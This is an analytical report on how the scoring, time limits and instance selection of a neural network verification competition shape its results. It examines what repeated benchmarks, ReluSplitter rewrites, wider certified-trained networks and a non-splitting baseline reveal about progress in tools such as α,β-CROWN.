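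| Invented example | Network A, strong tool | Network A, weaker tool | Network B, strong tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images the basic method proves (removed) | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Images left in the benchmark | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Of these, proved by the tool | 10 | 4 | 30 |
| Share proved of all 100 images | 90% | 84% | 70% |
| Share proved of the filtered set | 50% | 20% | 50% |

On network A, the strong tool proves 90 percent of all images but 50 percent of the filtered set. The filter also widens the gap between the two tools from six points to thirty. On network B, the strong tool proves a much smaller share of all images but the same share of the filtered set, so the filter hides the difference between the networks. If A were a small network and B a large one, the benchmark would show no effect of size.

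The real figures for CIFAR-100 are close to those in the first column. Müller and colleagues tested the medium-sized network, which the organisers still used in 2025. It misclassifies 45.4 percent of the test images, and a PGD attack breaks another 14.2 percent. CROWN alone proves 29.1 percent robust. Neither the attack nor CROWN settles the remaining 11.3 percent.

In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved 100 of the roughly 164 CIFAR-100 instances without a known counterexample, or 61 percent. If the images were typical of the undecided group, the tool can prove about 90 percent of all images for which the attack finds no counterexample on the two CIFAR-100 networks. The same estimate for TinyImageNet is 94 percent. The published solved shares of 64.5 and 87.5 percent are thus lower than α,β-CROWN would achieve on ordinary test images. This applies at least to these networks, whose training made them easier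 to verify, and at this small radius.

Some proposers adjust the radius for each image instead of discarding images. Oval21, a set of CIFAR-10 classifiers from a team at Oxford, used two searches per image in 2021 and 2022. One found the largest radius at which an attack fails, and the other the smallest radius at which a quick bound fails to prove the property. If ε₁ is the smaller result and ε₂ the larger, the instance uses

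ε = ⅓ε₁ + ⅔ε₂.

Suppose the quick bound fails from 2/255 upwards and the attack fails up to 8/255. The search then sets the radius to 6/255, where neither method decides the instance. For a network that is easier to verify, the search returns a larger radius, so the instance stays hard. The share of instances solved on such a benchmark is useful for comparing tools but shows little about how verification scales with the network.

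### Time limits under the six-hour cap

Because of the six-hour cap on summed time limits (21,600 seconds), a proposer who wants more instances must give each of them less time.

| Benchmark in 2025 | Instances | Limit per instance (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 20 | 21,600 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 | 20,000 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 100 | 20,000 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 116 | 21,576 |
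| Traffic signs | 45 | 480 | 21,600 |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | at most 1,200 on average | at most 21,600 |
| Collins Aerospace | 6 | at most 3,600 on average | at most 21,600 |

The odd limit of 116 seconds for ACAS Xu is simply six hours divided by 186, rounded down.

The α,β-CROWN team has moved towards more instances and shorter time limits. In 2022 it used 24 images and 200 seconds per image for each of the two CIFAR-100 networks that remain in the competition. By 2025 it used 100 images and 100 seconds per image. One image now changes the share of instances solved for a network by one percentage point instead of about four.

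Shorter time limits matter because, as Brix and colleagues note, the running time of branch and bound grows exponentially with the depth of splitting a proof needs. Suppose a tool bounds 1,000 cases per second, an invented rate, and a proof needs k levels of splits. If no branch closes early, there are 2ᵏ cases.

| Levels of splits | Cases | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 66 seconds |
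| 17 | 131,072 | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 17 minutes |
| 25 | 33.6 million | 9 hours |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 12 days |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 35 years |

With a limit of 100 seconds, the tool solves only the instance in the first row. The other five all count as timeouts, although one needs half a minute more and another needs decades. With a limit of 20 minutes, the tool would also solve the instances in the next two rows. The share of instances unsolved at 100 seconds therefore cannot show how much more time those instances need. To find out, researchers have to rerun the tools with longer limits, as they did in some of the experiments described later.

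Short limits also favour methods that start producing results at once. A tool that spent five minutes computing very tight bounds before its first split, and could then prove every property in seconds, would score nothing on CIFAR-100 but might win if the limit were an hour per instance.

The time limits also affect how teams build their tools. Teams lose no points for a timeout, so the best strategy is to keep trying until the time runs out. Brix and colleagues point out that a user with many properties to check would benefit from a tool that detects when it is unlikely to succeed and stops early. They propose a single time limit for the whole benchmark, which would reward stopping early. They also suggest giving the tool all properties of a network at once, because the organisers now restart it for every instance and it cannot reuse earlier work.

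### Points, penalties and speed

The organisers have changed the scoring rules twice since the first ranked edition in 2021.

| Result | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proof | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Correct violation | 10, or 1 if a simple attack finds it | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong answer | −100 | −100 | −150 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus for the fastest and second-fastest tool | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | none |

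In 2021 the organisers compared the tools' answers to decide which tools were wrong. Since 2022 a tool that reports a violation has had to supply a valid counterexample. Defining a valid counterexample became a problem in 2025, because rounding errors can differ between machines.

Since 2022, finding a violation has earned as many points as proving a property, even when the violation is easy to find. This can widen the gap between tools' scores. On the CORA benchmark in 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 22 properties and found 131 violations, while nnenum proved 19 and found 4. They earned 1,530 and 230 points, so nnenum had 15 percent of the winner's total. If a simple attack could find all the violations, the 2021 rules would have given them 351 and 194 points, raising nnenum's share to 55 percent.

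Bak and colleagues show how the speed bonus worked on one ACAS Xu instance from 2021. nnenum proved the property in 6.4 seconds and earned 12 points. Venus took 10.5 seconds and earned 11. VeriNet, OVAL and α,β-CROWN took between 41 and 65 seconds and earned 10 each. Under the rules in force since 2023, all five would earn 10, even though α,β-CROWN took ten times as long as nnenum.

Some tools need several seconds to start, for example to load libraries and get access to a GPU. To compare speeds fairly, the organisers ran each tool on trivial networks and subtracted its shortest time from all its run times. In 2021 this correction affected the ranking, because ERAN, a tool from ETH Zurich, had different start-up times in its CPU and GPU modes. With a single correction per tool, OVAL was third with 582.0 points and ERAN fourth with 581.1. With a separate correction for each mode, ERAN had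 643.4 points and OVAL 581.8. The organisers awarded third place to both tools.

Since 2023, the organizers have used the measured start-up time only to adjust the time limits. The adjustment still matters when limits are short. In 2025, NNV took 14.2 seconds to start and nnenum took 0.9 seconds. Without the adjustment, NNV would have spent 71 percent of the 20-second limit on each safeNLP instance starting up.

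### Normalised scores

Since the best tool's points on a benchmark always convert to a score of 100, every benchmark has the same weight, whether it contains 12 instances or 1,080.

As a result, the weight of a single instance varies greatly between benchmarks. In 2025, CORA made one recorded error on each of two benchmarks. On safeNLP, it earned 9,820 points for 982 correct answers, and the penalty reduced this to 9,670, lowering its score from 90.9 to 89.5. On Cersyve, it earned 110 points for solving 11 of the 12 instances, and the penalty reduced this to −40, lowering its score from 91.7 to 0. PyRAT solved eight Cersyve instances without an error and scored 66.7.

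Scores rank the tools of one year and do not measure how hard a problem the field can handle. A full score means only that no other tool did better. α,β-CROWN received 100 points for the vision transformer benchmark after solving 62.5 percent of its instances. If next year's networks were twice as large and every tool solved half as many instances, the scores would stay the same.

One tool's result can also change other tools' scores. Under the stricter check of counterexamples, NNV received credit for 190 proofs on CIFAR-100, and its 1,900 points set the maximum. α,β-CROWN's 1,290 points gave it a score of 67.9. Under the more tolerant check, 19 of NNV's answers counted as wrong and its total fell to −1,140. α,β-CROWN's score rose to 100.0, although its results had not changed.

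### Total counts and the share of safeNLP

Counts of solved instances avoid the problems of normalisation but give more weight to benchmarks with short time limits, which have room for more instances. In the regular track of 2025, 1,080 of the 2,699 instances, or 40 percent, came from safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. Its proposers set a limit of 20 seconds per instance, so 1,080 instances fill the six hours exactly.

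| Tool | Solved of all 2,699 | Solved of the 1,619 outside safeNLP |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 (95%) | 1,495 (92%) |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 (90%) | 1,367 (84%) |
| PyRAT | 2,092 (78%) | 1,114 (69%) |
| CORA | 1,872 (69%) | 890 (55%) |
| nnenum | 1,596 (59%) | 620 (38%) |

The order of these five tools stays the same without safeNLP, but the gaps widen. nnenum solved 62 percent as many instances as α,β-CROWN overall and 41 percent as many outside safeNLP. Part of that gap exists because nnenum did not enter five of the regular benchmarks.

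Large networks have little effect on the total number of instances a tool solves. Only three regular benchmarks, cGAN, TLL and NN4Sys, include networks with more than ten million parameters. Together they have 247 instances, 9 percent of the track, and many of those use much smaller networks. A tool that failed every instance in all three would lose fewer instances than one that failed a quarter of those in safeNLP. In the normalised score, however, the three benchmarks are worth up to 300 of the 1,600 points, while safeNLP is worth 100.

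## What repeated benchmarks show about progress

Scores only rank the tools within one year, so the closest thing to a repeated measurement is the number of instances solved on a benchmark used in more than one year. In their review of the first three editions, Brix and colleagues doubt that even this count measures progress well, since both the benchmarks and the tools change between editions. They think rerunning tools on another year's benchmarks does not help much, because teams tune some tools heavily to the benchmarks of their own year.

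The table gives recent results for five benchmarks that have returned several times.

| Benchmark | Year | Instances | Limit per instance (s) | Best tool | Solved share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 2025 | 186 | 116 | α,β-CROWN, nnenum, NeuralSAT | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 2026 | 186 | 116 | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Vibecheck | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2024 | 200 | 100 | α,β-CROWN | at least 62% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2025 | 200 | 100 | α,β-CROWN | 64.5% |
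| CIFAR-100 | 2026 | 200 | 100 | α,β-CROWN | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 2024 | 200 | 100 | α,β-CROWN | 87.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 2025 | 200 | 100 | α,β-CROWN | 87.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 2026 | 200 | 100 | Vibecheck | 89.0% |
| NN4Sys | 2025 | 194 | at most 111 on average | α,β-CROWN | 100% |
| NN4Sys | 2026 | 194 | 111 on average | α,β-CROWN | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 2024 | 200 | 100 | α,β-CROWN | 42.0% |
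| Vision transformers | 2025 | 200 | 100 | α,β-CROWN | 62.5% |
| Vision transformers | 2026 | 200 | 100 | α,β-CROWN | 61.5% |

The table leaves out two doubtful results: NNV's on CIFAR-100 in 2025 and ACT's on the vision transformers in 2026.

### ACAS Xu, the same 186 tasks every year

ACAS Xu is the only one of these benchmarks with fixed instances. Some of its properties originally took days to check. A check that took a day and now finishes within 116 seconds is at least 744 times faster. Part of the speedup comes from better machines, since a tool can now spread its work over 64 processor cores or a GPU. Teams can also tune their tools to the known instances. But methods matter a great deal too. On machines of equal cost, nnenum solved all 186 instances in 2025, while NNV solved 110.

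Fixed instances also allow a direct comparison of the same tool's results in two different years. The counts below come from Kaulen and colleagues for 2025 and Ladner and colleagues for 2026. Proofs are listed before the plus sign and counterexamples after it.

| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 + 47 | 139 + 47 |
| PyRAT | 139 + 46 | 139 + 47 |
| CORA | 137 + 46 | 137 + 47 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 + 47 | 139 + 44 |
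| nnenum | 139 + 47 | 139 + 44 |
| NNV | 71 + 39 | 130 + 47 |

NNV solved 67 more instances than the year before, with the same time limit and type of machine. The organisers adjust time limits for start-up, so the fall in NNV's start-up time from 14.2 to 8.2 seconds cannot explain the gain. The tool itself improved, but only to a level that other tools had already reached.

In 2026, NeuralSAT and nnenum each found three fewer counterexamples than in 2025. A rule change that year may partly explain nnenum's drop. The organisers checked every counterexample's input against the exact limits in the property, with no allowance for rounding, and judged one of nnenum's answers wrong. NeuralSAT had no wrong answers on this benchmark, so it must have failed to answer in time.

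ACAS Xu can no longer show progress in the number of instances the best tools solve. It can still show progress in speed, but α,β-CROWN's times have hardly changed. Excluding start-up time, the tool took about three seconds on a typical property in 2024, one to three seconds in 2025, and about two seconds in 2026. Teams have had little reason to make their tools faster since the organisers dropped the speed bonus in 2023.

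The Cersyve benchmark on safety certificates also appears to be fixed, because it has 12 networks with one instance each and its description mentions no random choice. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 instances in both years. PyRAT improved from two of the six proofs to five, and NeuralSAT from four to all six. PyRAT moved to a GPU machine in 2026, so better methods may not explain all of its gain.

### The CIFAR-10 set from 2020

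To measure progress, the organisers reran one benchmark from the first edition, a set of convolutional CIFAR-10 classifiers, as an unscored extra in 2021 and 2022. By 2022 so few instances remained unsolved that Brix and colleagues call it "a very insensitive measure for further improvements". For example, if a tool has solved 195 of 200 instances, a later one can gain at most 2.5 percentage points.

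The conditions of the three runs also differed. In 2020 each team used its own computers. In 2021 the organisers offered a machine with 48 processor cores or one with a V100 GPU, and in 2022 they added others, including one with a newer A10G GPU. Because the set earned no points, teams also had little reason to tune their tools to it.

Within two years, the tools could solve nearly every instance in a benchmark from 2020, but the results do not show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from better hardware.

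### CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with new images every year

In 2022 the α,β-CROWN team proposed four CIFAR-100 networks and one TinyImageNet network. For the CIFAR-100 networks still in use, it set 24 images and a limit of 200 seconds per image. When the benchmark returned in 2024, the team dropped two of the CIFAR-100 networks, including the largest, and cut the limit to 100 seconds. The shares solved in 2022 are not comparable with later ones, because removing the largest network probably made the benchmark easier and halving the time limit made it harder.

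Since 2024 the networks, the radius, the time limit and the number of instances have stayed the same. α,β-CROWN has also run on the same type of machine each year. The images change, however, and this alone moves the results. If a tool can solve a share p of all eligible images, the share it solves in a random sample of n images has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a tool solves 70% of instances on average, its score on a random sample of 200 images has a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so an unchanged tool could gain or lose nine points from one year to the next by chance. With 24 images, as in 2022, the standard deviation of a single score is 9.4 points.

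The best result on TinyImageNet did not change measurably over three editions. α,β-CROWN solved 174 instances in 2024, 175 in 2025 and 177 in 2026. PyRAT, a weaker tool, closed part of the gap by rising from 79 to 103 and then to 110. Its total gain of 15.5 percentage points is about three times the standard deviation of the difference. Most of that gain came in 2025, before PyRAT moved to a GPU.

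CIFAR-100 shows the largest rise of any series between 2025 and 2026, but all three tools with reliable results in both years rose together:

| Tool | 2025 | 2026 | Change in solved share |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100 + 29 | 127 + 33 | +15.5 points |
| NeuralSAT | 87 + 25 | 104 + 33 | +12.5 points |
| PyRAT | 61 + 25 | 88 + 31 | +16.5 points |

The shared rise suggests that the 2026 images were easier than the 2025 ones. Both yearly reports list the same version of NeuralSAT, with the same code identifier. If NeuralSAT did not change, its 12.5-point gain came from the images, and only about three points of α,β-CROWN's 15.5-point gain remain to be explained. α,β-CROWN gained only one point on TinyImageNet, where the network has a similar design and the radius and time limit are the same, which also suggests that most of its larger gain came from the images.

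The 2024 totals suggest that 2025 was the unusual year. In 2024 α,β-CROWN left 102 regular-track instances unsolved, 26 of them on TinyImageNet. At most 76 can have been on CIFAR-100, which gives the "at least 62%" in the first table. But some of the 76 were probably on the CORA benchmark, where α,β-CROWN left 27 instances unsolved in 2025 and 28 in 2026. If it left a similar number in 2024, it solved about 75 percent or more of CIFAR-100 that year. Rates of 75, 64.5 and 80 percent from 2024 to 2026 look more like the result of a hard set of images in 2025 than of steady progress, and a rise of five points in two years could be due to chance.

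Still, better tools may well account for part of the 15.5-point gain, which is more than three standard deviations and so larger than random draws from the same pool would rarely exceed. The version listed for NeuralSAT may also be out of date. Brix and colleagues list the same version of CORA for 2024 as Kaulen and colleagues list for 2025, although CORA's team changed its main method in between. NeuralSAT also solved 17 fewer instances on TinyImageNet in 2026 than in 2025, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT solved slightly more. Harder images could explain NeuralSAT's decline only if the other two tools had improved.

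### NN4Sys, a changing set of tasks under one name

The NN4Sys benchmark has existed since 2021, but its contents have changed. In 2021 it contained only networks that look up database records, and in 2022 it added networks that estimate the size of a query's result. By 2024 it had twelve networks, six of which choose the quality of a video stream, and in 2026 it had eleven, five of them for video. Comparing the share of problems solved in 2021 with the share solved in 2026 would therefore mean comparing results on different problems.

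The last two editions are more alike, with 194 instances each.

| Tool | Proved in 2025 | Proved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 194 | 194 |
| NeuralSAT | 120 | 121 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 163 |
| nnenum | 22 | 22 |
| NNV | 17 | 31 |

The results of NeuralSAT and nnenum hardly changed, so the benchmark as a whole probably did not become much easier. PyRAT's gain of 123 proofs therefore probably came from changes to the tool or its machine. PyRAT moved to a GPU and added support for version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format, which may have helped with the NN4Sys properties that compare a network's outputs on two different inputs. The results do not show how much each change contributed.

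Other benchmarks kept their names but changed in ways that favour the tools. On ReluSplitter, α,β-CROWN rose from 78 percent in 2025 to 100 percent in 2026, but the 2026 version has 120 instances instead of 220, and its average time limit is 180 seconds, compared with at most 98 before. On the power grid benchmark, α,β-CROWN rose from 63 to 68 of 69 instances. The 2026 time limits for that benchmark add up to 11.5 hours, although the rules allow only six. If the 2025 limits kept to the rule, the tools had about twice as long per instance in 2026.

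### Vision transformers: a gain that lasted

The competition added the vision transformer benchmark in 2023. The benchmark's descriptions for 2024, 2025 and 2026 list the same two networks, radius, filter and 100-second limit.

| Tool | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 84 | 125 | 123 |
| NeuralSAT | 11 | 67 | 63 |

α,β-CROWN's rise of 20.5 points in 2025 is more than four times the standard deviation of a difference between two samples. Unlike the jump on CIFAR-100, it has also survived a further edition, since α,β-CROWN solved almost as many instances in 2026. This makes it the best evidence in these series that the leading tool itself improved on a hard benchmark. The two networks stayed the same, however, so part of the gain may be tuning that would not carry over to other transformers.

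There was no further progress in 2026. PyRAT fell from 83 to 70 proofs despite its new GPU, and Vibecheck proved 111. Each change between 2025 and 2026 is small enough to be due to chance.

ACT received credit for proving all 200 properties in 2026, which would be a breakthrough if correct. But it solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, and the organisers penalised ten of its answers on other benchmarks. Because the proposers remove images with known counterexamples, a tool that wrongly reports every property as proved would probably lose no points on this benchmark. Until ACT's result is confirmed, α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs are the safer figure for 2026.

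### Proposals for measuring progress

In their three-year review, Brix and colleagues proposed that the organisers choose one challenging, representative and interesting benchmark each year and keep it as a scored benchmark in later editions. Keeping all the old benchmarks would be too much work for participants. They also suggested stricter limits on tuning, so that a new tool's result on an old benchmark would mean more.

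The competition has not adopted scored benchmarks designed to track progress. Kaulen and colleagues list them among their ideas for future competitions, and Ladner and colleagues list them again a year later. Many benchmarks now return and are scored every year, but the organisers did not choose them to track progress, and most get new instances.

A benchmark for tracking progress would need instances that the best tools cannot yet solve. In 2026, α,β-CROWN did not solve 77 vision transformer instances, 40 CIFAR-100 instances, and 22 of the 60 instances in Challenging Certified Training, a new set of image classifiers that its proposer designed to measure progress in complete verification.

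The designers would also have to choose between fixed and new instances. Fixed instances let teams tune their tools to each one. New instances prevent this but add random variation, which only a larger sample can reduce. With 1,000 images, the standard deviation would be about 1.4 points instead of 3.2, but under the six-hour cap each image would get only 21 seconds.

A simple tool that never changes could help show whether new instances are easier than old ones. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered such a baseline in 2026 under the name SuperSimple. It runs a PGD attack and then computes bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It solved 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances, so about half of that benchmark is now easy. On CIFAR-100 it found 33 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved nothing. It could therefore detect a change in the number of easy counterexamples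 there, but not in the difficulty of the proofs.

A more direct test is to run last year's tools on this year's instances. The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate competition version each year, and Ladner and colleagues have released the program that runs the competition, which anyone with a suitable server can use. Running the 2025 version of α,β-CROWN on the 2026 CIFAR-100 images would show how much of the 15.5-point rise comes from the tool. At 100 seconds per instance, the run would take at most five hours and 34 minutes.

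## Experiments that vary difficulty on purpose

The competition's benchmarks differ in many ways at once, but three other projects come closer to a controlled experiment. One adds unstable neurons to a network without changing the function it computes, one compares networks of two widths under a long time limit, and one runs a verifier that never splits.

### Adding unstable neurons without changing the function

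In 2025 Li and Nguyen, in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, introduced ReluSplitter, a program that takes an existing instance and makes it harder. It replaces a stable neuron with two unstable ones and a third that recombines their outputs. The replacement relies on the identity

t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t),

which holds for every number t.

Their example is a neuron ReLU(z) with z = x₁ + x₂ + 1, where x₁ lies between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. Then z lies between 3 and 7, so the neuron is always active and passes z on unchanged. ReluSplitter picks a number inside that range, such as 4.5, and sets t = z − 4.5. The replacement is

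a = ReLU(t), b = ReLU(−t), output = ReLU(a − b + 4.5).

For x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, z is 4 and t is −0.5. This gives a = 0, b = 0.5 and an output of 4, as before. But t can range from −1.5 to 2.5, so a and b are both unstable. This raises the example network's unstable neurons from two to four and its on/off combinations from 4 to 16.

The bounds also get looser. At t = 0 the exact output is 4.5, but the upper lines for a and b both reach 0.94 there, so linear bounds allow any output from 3.56 to 5.44. The original neuron caused no error. A tool can remove the new error by splitting on the sign of t, which turns one case into two.

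The rewritten network is also larger, which alone could slow a tool down, so Li and Nguyen built a control of the same size for each instance. The control replaces an always-active neuron with, for example, ReLU(0.3z) + ReLU(0.7z), which equals z and adds no unstable neurons.

They started with instances that the tools could solve within 60 seconds (ACAS Xu) or 120 seconds (three sets of image classifiers). In the fully connected networks, they rewrote the always-active neurons of the first ReLU layer, and in the convolutional networks, they rewrote all filters of that layer. They tripled the time limit for the rewritten versions. They ran each version five times and used the median time. In the table, 0 means the running time did not change, and 1 means the tool took twice as long as on the original.

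| Benchmark | Tool | Control, mean | Unstable version, mean | Unstable version, median | Unstable version, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (156 instances) | α,β-CROWN | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 5.72 |
| | nnenum | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 3.91 |
| | Marabou | 0.25 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 55.59 |
| Handwritten digits (41) | α,β-CROWN | 0.07 | 11.61 | 0.10 | 148.78 |
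| | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 5.39 | 0.29 | 65.16 |
| | nnenum | 0.58 | 6.49 | 3.73 | 53.66 |
| | Marabou | −0.23 | 5.59 | 0.72 | 19.04 |
| Oval21 (86) | α,β-CROWN | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.87 | 25.16 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 8.83 | 1.63 | 44.52 |
| Residual networks (67) | α,β-CROWN | 3.05 | 6.23 | 0.06 | 185.23 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.07 | 3.94 | 0.88 | 78.40 |

In most rows the control ran about as fast as the original, so the added size explains little of the slowdown. The exception is α,β-CROWN, which timed out on some of the residual network controls even though it quickly solved both the original and the unstable version. Li and Nguyen do not explain this.

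The means depend on a few extreme instances. α,β-CROWN's median slowdown on the digit classifiers was only 10 percent, but it timed out on three of the 41 instances. A run that first took 2.4 seconds and then hit the 360-second limit would count as a slowdown of 149, and three such runs would account for nearly all of the mean slowdown of 11.61. The true slowdown on those instances could be much larger.

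The low medians are consistent with the finding by Troxell and colleagues that the share of unstable neurons predicts timeouts poorly. If the bounds prove a property almost immediately, they often still do so after the rewrite, and start-up accounts for most of the running time. The added neurons matter mainly when the proof already needs a search. On ACAS Xu they had no measurable effect on α,β-CROWN, probably because it can split the five inputs instead of the neurons.

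Li and Nguyen also tested whether more time would help. They reran 55 rewritten instances from Oval21 and the residual networks on which α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT had timed out, this time with a limit of 20 minutes. Only seven became solvable. They describe the new limit as ten times longer, but it is ten times the 120 seconds allowed for the original instances and 3.3 times the 360 seconds allowed for the rewritten ones. If the number of cases doubles with each level of splits, the extra time allows fewer than two more levels.

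The competition added 220 ReluSplitter instances in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 77.7 percent of them, PyRAT 35.0 percent and nnenum 10.9 percent. These gaps reflect more than sensitivity to unstable neurons, because some of the source networks are convolutional. Li and Nguyen had excluded nnenum from their own convolutional tests because it often timed out on such networks even when ReluSplitter had not rewritten them.

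The 2026 version appears to have a cleaner design. Ladner and colleagues list 20 properties, 104 networks and 120 instances, which would fit 20 original instances with five rewrites each. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 120, with 96 proofs and 24 counterexamples. Both counts are multiples of six, as expected if each property appears in six equivalent versions. NeuralSAT's 84 proofs and ACT's 90 are also multiples of six, so those tools may have solved either all six versions of a property or none. If so, the rewrites did not affect which properties they could solve within the time limit.

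Finding counterexamples should be no harder on a rewritten network, because an attack uses the function's values and gradients, which stay the same almost everywhere. Even SuperSimple, which has no branch and bound, found all 24 counterexamples in 2026, though it completed only 28 of the 96 proofs.

ReluSplitter shows that two networks with the same function and nearly the same parameter count can differ a hundredfold in verification time because they represent that function differently. This result is weaker evidence about what happens when engineers build larger networks, because training doesn't normally produce pairs of neurons that cancel each other exactly. A verification tool could also find and merge such pairs before it starts, so the test partly measures preprocessing. Troxell and colleagues add that ReluSplitter varies only one source of difficulty.

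### Wider networks and a limit of 1,000 seconds

For the 2026 edition, Konstantin Kaulen proposed a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, which came out of a much larger test. Kaulen trained six convolutional image classifiers, a standard and a wider network for each of three combinations of dataset and radius. The training method was MTL-IBP, which trains networks to resist attacks and to have tight interval bounds. Kaulen then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

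Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (5 percent) timed out, using 35 days of computing time. The table gives Ladner and colleagues' published results as percentages of all test images. The last two columns follow from the others. An image counts as violated if the network classifies it correctly but the tool neither proved it robust nor timed out.

| Dataset and radius | Width | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Timed out | Violated | Timeouts among images not violated |
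|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 10.9 | 9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 10.8 | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 20.4 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 21.8 | 4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 11.0 | 8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 9.5 | 12% |

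At a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out more than twice as often on the wider network as on the standard one. With 10,000 images per network, chance in the choice of images cannot explain the difference. The share of violated images stayed at 11 percent, so the wider network appears harder to prove robust but not less robust. Its true share of robust images lies between 60.3 and 74.6 percent, compared with 66.0 to 72.6 percent for the standard network, so either network could be the more robust one.

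At 8/255, width made no difference to timeouts. Both networks timed out far less often than those at 2/255, although the allowed set was four times as large in every direction. This is partly because the 8/255 networks misclassify more images and have more counterexamples, which leaves fewer images that need a proof. Even with the adjustment for this in the last column, the timeout rate at 8/255 is less than half the lowest rate at 2/255.

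Training probably explains this, because Kaulen trained each network for the radius at which it was later tested. Bounds loosen as the radius grows, so training for a large radius has to constrain the network more to keep them tight, which usually lowers accuracy. The networks trained for 8/255 classify only 57 percent of images correctly, against about 84 percent for those trained for 2/255. Since the comparison changes both the radius and the training, isolating the effect of the radius would require testing the same network at several radii.

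*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, 2025) reports that training can also change how much the radius affects verification difficulty. The method trains neurons to behave consistently, which leaves fewer of them unstable and tightens the bounds. In tests on three image datasets, these networks remained easy to verify at different radii, while networks trained by other methods became harder to verify as the radius grew.

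Training could account for part of the effect of width. The wider CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 gained 1.8 points in accuracy and lost 5.8 points in proofs. Training with less weight on tight bounds would produce the same pattern. Ladner and colleagues do not report that weight for the six networks, or say how much wider the wide ones are. They also have only one network for each combination, so chance in training may have played a role. A stronger test would be to train several networks at each width with identical settings.

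Greater width can raise both the number of cases and the time each case takes. The timeout counts do not show which effect was larger.

A construction by Troxell and colleagues shows that size does not have to add any cases at all. For each input x, which may vary between α and β, the first layer computes

t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β).

Both ReLU terms are 0 over the whole allowed range, so the result is always the constant t. The rest of the network receives a single fixed point, and the designer can make it any depth and width without changing the answer. In exact arithmetic, even plain interval bounds prove the property in one pass, whatever the number of parameters. A larger network of this kind only takes more time and memory per pass.

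### The 60 instances drawn from the long runs

To choose instances for the competition, Kaulen sorted the results of the long runs by how long α,β-CROWN took. From each network, Kaulen drew two instances that took under 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that timed out. This gave 60 instances, including 18 known timeouts. The time limit in the competition averaged 360 seconds.

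| Tool | Proved | Violated | Solved share |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 63% |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 55% |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 33% |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 27% |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 18% |
| n2v (a Python successor to NNV) | 0 | 4 | 7% |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 5% |

CORA and ACT entered the benchmark but solved none of its instances. α,β-CROWN solved 95 percent of the full set and 63 percent of the sample, on the same six networks. The choice of instances accounts for most of this gap, since known timeouts make up 30 percent of the sample and 5 percent of the full set. The shorter time limit probably explains some of the rest.

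In the long runs, α,β-CROWN had solved 42 of the 60 instances, four more than in the competition, so the competition result gives no sign that it has since solved any of the 18 that timed out. Another tool might have, because instances that are hard for α,β-CROWN may be easier for other methods. No other tool solved more than 33 instances, so the totals do not show whether any of the 18 were among them.

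The number of proofs ranges from 0 to 27 and separates the tools clearly, which makes the benchmark useful for comparing methods at the limit of their ability. It is a much weaker measure of how verification scales with width than the 60,000 runs, because Kaulen drew the same number of easy and hard instances from every network. Each network contributes three timeouts, whether it had many or few.

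The long runs could also show how much a higher time limit helps. Ladner and colleagues publish only the number of timeouts. If they also reported how many instances were solved between 100 and 1,000 seconds, readers could see what the last tenfold increase in time gained. In branch and bound, ten times as much time allows about three more levels of splits.

### A baseline that never splits

SuperSimple runs only a PGD attack and bound propagation on the unchanged instances. Kaulen entered it partly to find benchmarks that have become too easy to be useful for measuring progress.

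In the 2026 regular track, SuperSimple solved 1,551 instances, compared with 3,164 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple found 85 percent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but completed 27 percent as many proofs. More than half of the instances it solved, 823, came from the safeNLP benchmark. Outside that benchmark, it solved 35 percent as many instances as α,β-CROWN.

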